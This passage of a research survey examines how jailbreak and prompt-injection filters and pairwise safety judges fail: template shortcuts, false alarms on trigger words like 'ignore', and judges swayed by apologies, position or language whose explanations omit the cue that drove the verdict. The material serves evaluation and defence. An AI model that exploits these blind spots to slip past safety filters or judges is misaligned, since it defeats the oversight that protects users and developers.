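where the bottom line multiplies the weights of every two candidates by their similarity and adds up the results, including each candidate paired with itself. Candidates with no chance of success have a weight of 0 and drop out, so a large pool of failures doesn't look like redundancy. With equal weights and 500 candidates in groups of five, a similarity of 0.8 within groups and 0 between them, the formula gives 119, the same as before.

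The leaderboard also computes this number as if no two successful candidates overlapped and divides the result by N_eff. The ratio is 1 if the successes are all distinct and grows as more of them are variations on one idea. The leaderboard multiplies the estimated cost of an attack by this ratio, so exaggerating the overlap would make a model look safer than it is.

Because the researchers assembled the candidates themselves, they know which techniques each one contains and don't need an encoder to infer them. But their rule discards only what every candidate shares. If one candidate in 500 lacks the persona, the persona counts toward the overlap among the other 499, much as centering leaves in place a template that only some texts share. The overlap also measures shared techniques rather than shared outcomes. Two candidates may have most of their techniques in common yet succeed on different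 requests, or exploit the same weakness without sharing any techniques. The leaderboard records each candidate's success rate, and comparing which requests each one succeeds on would measure the correlation of outcomes directly.

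## Do jailbreak filters recognise attacks or familiar wording?

A simple jailbreak filter works like a duplicate check. It looks for close matches between a user's prompt and a store of known attacks, so it can produce the same false and missed matches. Detectors trained on labelled examples don't search a store, but they can still learn the surface features of those examples instead of what made the harmful ones harmful.

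### The nearest known attack

The filter that Alanova and colleagues tested blocks a prompt if it is similar enough to any of 13,811 stored attacks. To build this store, which they call a codebook, they took 15,237 unsafe English prompts from a public collection of prompt injections, texts that try to override a model's existing instructions. They removed duplicates and malformed entries and kept a prompt only if at least one of two guard models (models that screen text for harm) also classed it as unsafe.

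The filter was tested on four sets of prompts. The first came from the same public collection as the codebook. The second, SafeGuard, is another collection of prompt injections, with heavily templated attacks. The third, JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them. The fourth, NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, covers many kinds of unsafe content.

The AUC is the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. A more practical measure is recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of attacks the filter catches when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts. The limit has to be strict because attacks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate blocks about ten harmless prompts for every attack it could catch.

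| Test set (English) | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The codebook's own source | 0.829 | 25.6% |
| SafeGuard | 0.993 | 91.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 or 0.719 | 23.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 3.3% |

Alanova and colleagues give two AUCs for JailbreakBench without explaining the difference. The 23.0% recall comes from the analysis with the higher AUC. That recall is also imprecise, because 1% of 100 harmless prompts is a single prompt, so the threshold depends on the scores of one or two prompts.

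Encoders with similar AUCs can have very different recall. On a Chinese translation of the first test set, two encoders had AUCs of 0.781 and 0.733, but at a 1% false-positive rate one detected 21.6% of the attacks and the other 4.8%.

### More stored attacks, more false alarms

The researchers also ran the filter with only a quarter of the codebook. They don't state the threshold for this experiment, but the results fit their usual 0.66.

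| Test set (English) | Recall, quarter of the codebook | Recall, full codebook | False-positive rate, quarter | False-positive rate, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The codebook's own source | 94.8% | 98.1% | 63.2% | 80.1% |
| SafeGuard | 82.4% | 94.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 62.0% | 80.0% | 28.0% | 55.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.9% | 28.8% | 5.5% | 11.8% |

Both rates rose, as they must when a store grows. The false-positive rate on Aegis went from 5.5% to 11.8%. If the stored attacks produced false matches independently, it would have reached 1 − 0.945⁴, or about 20%. The rise was presumably smaller because many stored attacks resemble each other and match the same harmless prompts.

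Enlarging the store at a fixed threshold has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, so we can't tell from these figures whether a larger store makes a better filter. A fair comparison would reset the threshold for each store size to give the same false-positive rate.

The same caution applies to the study's most impressive result. Alanova and colleagues sent the attacks to three chatbots with and without the filter. On prompts from the codebook's own source, the filter cut successful attacks by 96.2% on average, although it caught only a quarter of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The chatbot test must have used a much looser setting. In one run, the five attacks that succeeded were 62.5% of those that got past the filter, so it had blocked all but 8 of 500. In the English codebook experiment, catching 98% of these attacks meant also flagging 80% of the harmless prompts.

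The average reduction on SafeGuard was only 50.0% despite the filter's high recall, partly because the attacks it missed were more effective than average. In a Russian translation, 28% of the attacks got past the filter, but these included 47% of the attacks that succeeded against the chatbot Qwen3-4B. Recall overstated the protection because it counts every attack equally.

### Templates, topic and difficulty

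Alanova and colleagues attribute the contrast between the test sets to templates. They think the filter works when attacks follow stock patterns close to the codebook's stored attacks, and fails on more varied prompts. The results for test attacks from the same collection as the stored ones don't fit this explanation. The researchers class these attacks as templated too, yet the filter caught only 25.6% of them at a 1% false-positive rate.

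The fixed-threshold results suggest a different reason. In the two templated sets, 98% and 94% of the attacks scored above the threshold. But so did 80% of the harmless prompts from the codebook's source, compared with under 2% of SafeGuard's. The high score on SafeGuard therefore depends heavily on harmless prompts that look nothing like attacks.

SafeGuard also seems easy for other methods. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a quite different kind of detector only on other collections, and it reached an AUC of 0.994 on SafeGuard.

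Templates explain the poor result on Aegis better, since only 29% of its unsafe prompts scored above the threshold. But Aegis also differs in topic because it covers unsafe content in general. A store of prompt injections may have no close neighbour for a hateful or violent request, whether or not the request uses a template.

Translation tests provide some evidence that the filter recognises attacks rather than familiar wording. The researchers translated the SafeGuard prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic and compared them with the same English codebook. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate was still 78.5–87.7%, so the encoder can't have relied on matching English words. However, a translated attack keeps its structure as well as its aim, and the filter could be responding to either.

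### Detectors that learn from examples

Fomin's detector takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is an attack. Training such a detector takes little compute, so it is practical to train many on different selections of data.

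The data came from 18 public collections with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails, and ordinary material such as company emails. Fomin merged two closely related collections for testing. Of the resulting 17, six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. A detector could classify the prompts in those eleven correctly just by identifying which collection they came from.

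The usual test, cross-validation, splits the prompts at random into five parts, trains the filter on four and tests it on the fifth, so every collection appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains on all the collections but one and tests on the missing one. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen collections. The chance that a randomly chosen harmless prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

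The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar sources varied greatly between collections. For one set of prompt injections, accuracy on new prompts fell from 94.5% when the detector had trained on others from the same source to 69.1% when it had not. For SafeGuard, it fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. When each set of harmful requests was left out of training, the detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

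Collections that mix attacks with harmless prompts also showed a gap, so sources with a single label can't be the whole cause. The average loss on five mixed collections was 12.5 points.

A detector's accuracy can drop on an unseen collection even if it doesn't rely on surface features, because the collection may contain a kind of attack that no other collection covers. Fomin tested this by leaving out whole categories. When AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out of training, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so much of the detector's success on each had come from training on the other.

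Pooling may also contribute to the gap. The AUC of 0.912 combines scores from detectors trained on different data, and the scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some collections to 0.73 for another. This variation is still a problem for anyone deploying a filter, because they have to set the threshold before the new prompts arrive.

### Features tied to one collection

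To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can name. Fomin trained a detector on these features, retrained it with each collection missing in turn, and measured how much of its weight each feature kept:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

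A feature's retention is the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾/wⱼ across all collections i, where wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the detector trained on all the data and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight in the detector trained without collection i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data. Removing any one of 17 collections leaves the weight at 1.8 or more, but removing the 18th lowers it to 0.06. The feature's retention is then 0.06/2.0, or 0.03. Retention is negative if removing a collection changes the weight's sign.

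Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share on Llama fell to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rose to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

A feature with low retention depends on one collection for its weight, but it may still be relevant to safety. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a secret password. Mosscap's prompts all share the same opening instructions, and hardly any other prompts in the data involve stealing a password. A feature that detects password theft and a feature that detects those instructions could therefore both lose their weight when Mosscap is removed, though only the second is a nuisance feature.

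Deleting the 14 Llama shortcuts barely lowered the detector's average AUC on the mixed collections (from 0.867 to 0.866), apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

The autoencoder's features clearly contained information about each prompt's source. A separate classifier used them to identify which of the 18 collections a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. High accuracy is unsurprising because company emails and password attacks differ in subject as well as style. The result doesn't show how much the safety detector used this information.

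Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the collections. Overall performance fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The effect differed sharply between sources, with results improving by 21.4 points on a set of injections in emails and falling by 34.4 points on a set of injections in the output of software tools. Some of the information that identifies the source evidently also helps to identify attacks, so a general method for removing it is likely to make attack detection worse.

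Six other standard remedies did little better. They included giving small collections more weight, balancing the types of attack, and training a network to hide the source of each prompt. The largest gain was 0.7 points, from deleting the shortcut features on Gemma.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

A detector's measured performance depends as much on the harmless prompts as on the attacks. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tried to detect attacks from changes in a model's uncertainty about the next word as it processes a prompt. On two of three models, the measure that worked best was the share of steps at which this uncertainty moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. They compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary harmless ones, then replaced the ordinary prompts with JailbreakBench's harmless set.

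| Model | AUC with ordinary harmless prompts | AUC with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

The harmful requests were the same in both columns. An AUC of 0.348 means that in about 65% of pairs, the harmless prompt looked more like an attack than the harmful request did. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful.

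Some of the prompts that JailbreakBench labels harmless are debatable. One asks for an email that prompts a user for login credentials, which could be used for phishing. Others, such as a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste, are plainly legitimate. A few doubtful labels could lower the AUC towards 0.5 but wouldn't push it well below 0.5.

This test still compares prompts from different sources, since the harmful requests came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Differences in length or phrasing between the sources could explain the reversal, and Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with simple length and wording baselines to future work. The codebook study used JailbreakBench's own harmful requests, which are a better match. In that study, the filter flagged 80% of the harmful prompts and 55% of the harmless ones, so it could still partly separate them.

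Over-defence means flagging harmless prompts because they contain alarming words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for it called NotInject. They ranked words by how much more often each appeared in prompt injections than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three human raters then narrowed the list to 113 trigger words, such as "ignore". GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. A typical example is a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code.

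| Guard | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu compare the guards' accuracy on NotInject with the 50% expected from random guessing, but 50% is not a meaningful baseline because every sentence in the set is harmless, so a guard that never flags anything would score 100%. The second column is a more useful comparison. PromptGuard and Deepset flagged most harmless prompts of any kind, so trigger words could not raise their false-positive rates much. ProtectAIv2 flagged fewer, and its false-positive rate tripled on NotInject, which is better evidence that it had learned to react to particular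 words. But the two sets of harmless prompts also differ in other ways, and a cleaner test would use the same sentences with the trigger words replaced.

InjecGuard, in the last row, is Li and Liu's own detector. They gave an early version each token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classed as attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, and they retrained the detector with these sentences added to its training data. The share of NotInject sentences it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks it caught rose slightly.

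GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences from the same kind of instructions, so the detector may have partly learned what that model's harmless sentences look like. The false-positive rate also fell on harmless prompts outside NotInject, from 18.6% to 14.3%, but this improvement was much smaller than the one on NotInject.

Over-defence persists in newer guards. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested guards on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23.0% of them, the largest Qwen3Guard 19.8% and the smaller of two Granite Guardian models 72.1%. On NotInject, guards from all three families produced more false alarms when prompts contained more trigger words.

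A low false-positive rate on such prompts does not prove that a guard understands them. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2.0% of PHTest, largely because it flagged very little overall. On six other safety test sets, its average F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 36 out of 100, compared with 85 for WildGuard.

Lek and colleagues' own guard did well on both counts, with 12.1% of PHTest flagged and an F1 of 85. Most guards predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". This one estimates how probable the whole text would be under each label and compares the two:

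score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

Every word contributes to the score, so one alarming word should count for less. The guard flagged none of the NotInject sentences.

### Separating the template from the request

Many jailbreaks combine a reusable template with a specific harmful request, often called the payload. Most test sets pair attack templates with harmful requests and ordinary wording with harmless ones. Suppose one detector responds only to templates and another only to harmful requests. The table shows what each would do, using the cat email as the harmless request.

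| Prompt | Detector of templates | Detector of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attack template with a harmful request | Flags | Flags |
| Attack template with the cat email | Flags | Passes |
| Harmful request alone | Passes | Flags |
| Cat email alone | Passes | Passes |

Both detectors would have perfect recall and no false positives on a test set containing only the first and last rows. They differ only on the two middle rows, and which detector is right about those depends on whether the filter is meant to recognise attack templates or harmful requests.

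In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. Most of the jailbreaks they collected were templates with a gap for the request. They filled each gap with a different harmful request so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests.

This removes one shortcut, but a detector could still do very well by recognising templates. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks use only 76 templates, an average of 39 prompts each, and the harmless prompts all come from a separate collection of chatbot conversations. Because the prompts are dated, the researchers could test what happens as new templates appear. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The rise suggests that it had partly learned the first month's templates, though it still caught most of the new ones.

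Piet and colleagues also used the separation to build a detector that doesn't depend on wording. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, GPT-4o-mini splits the prompt into template and request, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small language model. If the replies cover at least five types of harm, the system classes the template as a jailbreak.

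At a 1% false-positive rate, the template test caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply. A detector that the researchers retrained every week on its own classifications did better on the collected jailbreaks, catching 99.8% of them, including unsuccessful ones. But the template test did better on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the training data. Among those that produced harmful replies, it caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

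The template test uses an automated moderation tool to decide which replies are harmful, and that tool can react to vocabulary too. Some of its false alarms came from exchanges whose prompts contained words such as "wound" or "abuse".

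## What sways a model that compares two answers?

The moderation tool in that template test graded one reply at a time. To find out which of two models is safer, researchers often use pairwise judging instead, where a judge model picks between the two models' replies to the same prompt. Counting its verdicts over many prompts gives each model a win rate. *Two to Tango* (2026), for example, has its judge pick the reply that is "safer and still appropriately helpful".

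An artifact test changes only how a reply is presented, to check whether anything besides safety affects the judge model's verdict. The judge compares the altered reply with the original or with a reply from another model. Many judges also favour a reply because of its position, either first or second, so researchers run every comparison in both orders and average the results.

### Five features and eleven judges

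Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran such tests on safety verdicts. Trained annotators wrote 576 prompts, and five models supplied the replies, which formed 2,303 pairs. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse, and the rest covered sexually explicit material, toxic language, misinformation and self-harm. The researchers varied five features.

- Apology: the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", placed before the unchanged reply.
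- Citation: an opening that credits Wikipedia and academic research, with an invented source at the end.
- Length: a longer rewording by Command R, which had instructions to add no new information.
- Offer of other help: a closing line that asks whether the user needs anything else.
- Position: which reply comes first.

The first test paired each reply with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The first five columns of numbers show how often the altered copy won minus how often it lost, in percentage points. For position, a positive number means the judge favoured the first of two identical replies. In the second test, the judge compared replies from two different models. The researchers then altered every reply from one model, or swapped the order, and measured how far the win rate moved. The last two columns show the results for apologies and position.

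| Judge | Apology | Citation | Longer wording | Offer of help | First place | Apology, two models | First place, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | −19 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 64 | 12 | 4 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | 8 | −4 | −36 | −8 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | −3 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −12 |
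| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | −9 | −22 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | −4 | −5 | −17 | −1 | 4 | −16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −16 | −12 | 10 | −11 | 10 | −29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −10 | −25 | −14 | 5 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −4 | −14 | 0 | 0 | 13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | −7 | −9 | 2 | 1 | 12 | −23 |

Apologies had much less effect in the second test, because replies from different models usually differ in other ways too. In the logistic model of a biased judge, such differences can reduce an apology's effect. Suppose an apology adds 1 unit to a reply's apparent safety. If the two replies are otherwise identical, it raises the apologetic reply's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If the apologetic reply is already 3 units safer than the other, its chance rises only from 95% to 98%, and if it is 3 units less safe, from 5% to 12%.

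Nearly all the larger judges recognised two identical replies as a tie, but several strongly favoured the reply in one position when the replies differed.

Neither the longer wording nor the offer of help changed any win rate by more than 2 points. The judges' instructions may partly explain the result for length, because one of their two worked examples compares a reply with a longer rewording of itself and gives "Tie" as the correct answer. Neither example shows a tie between replies that differ only by an apology.

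Fake citations lowered the win rate by up to 8 points, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant do not settle why. An invented source arguably makes misinformation more harmful, because it makes a false claim more convincing. A judge may therefore be right to mark down an answer that has one, which means a fake citation isn't clearly a nuisance feature.

Agreement with human raters was a poor guide to which judges resisted these features. Llama 3 70B agreed with the raters most often (71%) but still favoured apologies by 66 points. Command R Plus resisted almost everything in the first test but had one of the two lowest agreement rates (62%). Calling ties too readily would explain both of Command R Plus's results, and the published figures don't rule this out. The agreement rates are also hard to interpret because the judges and raters had different instructions. When both replies were equally safe,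 the judges had to call a tie, but the raters could pick the better-written one.

### Why an apology looks like safety

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. Suppose half the replies in a judge's training data are refusals and half are harmful answers, and that 90% of the refusals and 5% of the harmful answers contain an apology. Labelling every apologetic reply safe and every other reply unsafe would then be right 92.5% of the time. Training will reinforce that rule because an apology followed by harmful instructions is as rare in such data as pairs like the cat email and the lease email are in an encoder's training batch.

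Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant propose this explanation but didn't examine any judge's training data. It also doesn't account for Command R's result.

Apologies were once a useful cue, but by early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic models apologised in only 0–4% of refusals. At 4%, the same rule would be right about half the time. Other developers' models still vary. Li and colleagues found apologies in 14% of refusals by Qwen3-8B and 61% of those by Qwen3-32B. A judge biased towards apologies would tend to rate Qwen3-32B safer than Qwen3-8B because it apologises more often when it refuses.

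Newer refusals often offer help with something else, as 55% did across the 16 models in the study. These offers had little effect on most of the 2024 judges, but a judge trained on recent refusals could learn to treat them as a sign of safety. Some keyword checks still rely on the apologies common in older refusals. *SafeSteer* (2026) counts any reply that contains "I'm sorry" or "I apologize" as a refusal, whatever follows.

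### Panels of judges

If judges have different biases, a majority vote might cancel them out. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels: the larger judge from each of the five families, the smaller judge from each, and a hand-picked panel of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose the last two models partly because one favours the second reply and the other favours the first. The hand-picked panel was least affected by the artifacts, though apologies and position still influenced it. It agreed with the raters 70% of the time, close to the best single judge.

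The table of individual judges shows why. Command R Plus nearly always called a tie, so the panel favoured the apology only when the other two judges both did. If those two chose independently, they would both favour it in about 30% of pairs (0.66 × 0.46). Voting reduces a bias that most judges share but doesn't remove it. The researchers also picked the three judges using results from the same data, so the panel may do worse on new replies.

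Judges also tend to make errors on the same comparisons. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human raters on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages, with a separate verdict on safety. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another of the five was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38% for these judges. A majority vote of the five scored slightly below the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

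### Position in newer judges

Some disagreement between the two orders is ordinary noise. If a judge picks the better reply with probability p in each order, independently, its two verdicts conflict with probability

2p(1 − p)

which can never exceed 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use this ceiling to identify judges that follow position. In their panel of open models, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the replies swapped places. The rate for Gemma 2 was 78.8%. A judge that ignored content and picked the first reply with probability q would reverse with probability q² + (1 − q)², so Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

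These models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. On one set of long outputs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs. Judges vary widely even on the same material. In a test on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first once. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

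Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the position a judge prefers can depend on the layout of the prompt. Their judges compared two summaries of a news article, with the article placed either before or after them. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. A judge's preference for the first or second answer in one study may therefore not hold for a prompt with a different layout.

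The researchers think judges fall back on position when they can't tell which summary is better, but their evidence is indirect. The pairs on which verdicts reversed had an average cosine similarity of 0.876, compared with 0.868 for the rest, so the reversals weren't limited to the most similar pairs. However, the explanation is about how close two summaries are in quality, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

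Position bias also affects safety training that uses a pairwise judge to reward a model's behaviour. In one training run for *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge preferred the first of two records of the model's actions about 60% of the time. Randomising their order kept the bias from favouring either record on average, but the bias still added noise to the reward.

### A preference for English

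Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether the language of an answer affects pairwise verdicts. They used 11,478 multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. Seven judges each chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, with an instruction to ignore the language. The researchers defined the preference for English as

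accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right

A judge's preference is the difference between its two accuracies, so a judge with accuracies of 90% and 70% would have a preference of 20 points. Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English answers, while M-Prometheus almost always favoured answers in the question's language.

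One possible explanation is that judges prefer fluent text, meaning text they find easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token given the text before it) )

Zhou and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the judges' preferences. The first used only the difference in perplexity between the two answers, and the second also used their languages. Adding the languages improved the fit, by a large amount for Yoruba and much less for Chinese, so fluency did not explain the whole bias. Perplexity mattered too, but for M-Prometheus its correlation with preference was only −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9–16% of the variation.

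The test probably understates the role of fluency. To measure perplexity fairly, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style, and errors in the rewriting would make perplexity look less important and language more important. Poor comprehension could also look like bias. Two of the judges did little better than chance on Yoruba and Swahili even when both answers were in the same language, so they may choose English answers because they can't assess answers in those two languages.

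The questions came from exams, so the study doesn't show how much the language of a reply affects a safety verdict. Judges can do badly on safety in less common languages. On pairs of Yoruba replies, Mikhailov and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini and two Llama models matched the raters' safety verdicts only 6% of the time, because the raters nearly always called a tie while the judges nearly always picked a winner.

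### Reasons that leave out the cue

If a judge model's explanations included what influenced its verdicts, a researcher could find biased verdicts by reading them. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labeled each text with when it was written or who wrote it, then swapped the labels within each pair and changed nothing else.

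| Judge and texts | First text chosen when labelled 2025 (other 1950) | First text chosen when labelled 1950 (other 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 72% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% |

Labels about the author also had an effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were reversed. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time, but 61% when the "human" and "LLM" labels were swapped. With only 100 pairs, a 30-point difference is well beyond chance, but the differences of 3 to 7 points that were common for the author labels could easily be noise.

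The judges' explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label. Most verdicts would have been the same without the labels, so even fully candid explanations would mostly have left them out. But where swapping the labels changed 30 verdicts in 100, some explanations should have mentioned them.

The labels are less clearly irrelevant than an apology, because an answer from 1950 may well be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can use such information without mentioning it. The output format may have contributed, because the judge had to give its verdict before writing its explanation.

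Mikhailov and colleagues had judges write the explanation before the verdict, and the results were no more reassuring. People who saw only the explanations for wrong verdicts inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of them and the correct verdict from only 2%. A clear, consistent explanation is therefore little evidence that the verdict is right.

### Liking familiar text or better text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than they deserve. A judge that often votes for its own outputs doesn't necessarily have this bias, because a strong model's outputs may be better, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own outputs with "gold" scores that stand in for their true quality.

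Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified a further problem. Earlier studies had looked at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and counted every vote for it as self-preference. But a judge that got a question wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself at all. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference:

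self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

| Judge and task | Votes for own wrong answer | Self-preference after the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, news summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 points |

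Repeating four earlier studies in this way removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some large models still showed a substantial bias, but their figures are based on few examples (50 for Qwen2.5 72B and 58 for Llama 3.3 70B).

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor replies from models in their own family by comparing the support that the same replies received from different judges. Qwen's replies got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for others instead would have shown a 16-point bias for Qwen and none for Yi, largely because Qwen's replies were the best and Yi's the worst.

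Much of this lift is associated with familiarity. Judges found replies from their own family easier to predict, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other replies. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that judges reward familiarity itself, because good writing may also be easier to predict. Adding human verdicts on quality didn't shrink the effect, which counts against that alternative, but the two raters agreed on only two thirds of the items, so their verdicts are a rough control. Awuni and colleagues say a direct test would vary how predictable replies are without changing their quality.

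The problem seems smaller for safety verdicts. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favoured related models by an average of 1.7 points on safety, compared with 5.7 on overall quality. But judges differed widely. GPT-4o mini favoured its own replies on safety by 11.1 points, while GPT-5 marked the same replies down by 6.2.

### When readers' tastes are a defence

A judge's preference for longer or more polished answers may match its readers' preferences. Length is the best-studied case. In an experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer of two summaries won 74% of the decided comparisons. That figure doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because a longer summary can hold more information. After the researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length, the longer one still won 57%.

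Mikhailov and colleagues could compare judges with human raters because both gave verdicts on the same pairs of replies. In the percentages, a tie counts as half a vote for each reply.

| Question | People favour the longer reply | Judges favour the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more relevant? | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| Which sounds more natural? | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| Which is more truthful? | 57.2% | 63.4% |
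| Which is safer? | 51.0% | 57.2% |
| Which is better overall? | 67.8% | 71.0% |

On relevance and overall quality, the judges' preference for longer replies mostly matches the raters'. The gap between judges and raters on overall quality disappeared when the two replies were of similar length and grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. On safety, the raters had almost no preference for length, but all 12 judges tended to prefer the longer reply. Their preference for it exceeded the raters' by between 1.4 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 15.6 points (Qwen2.5 72B).

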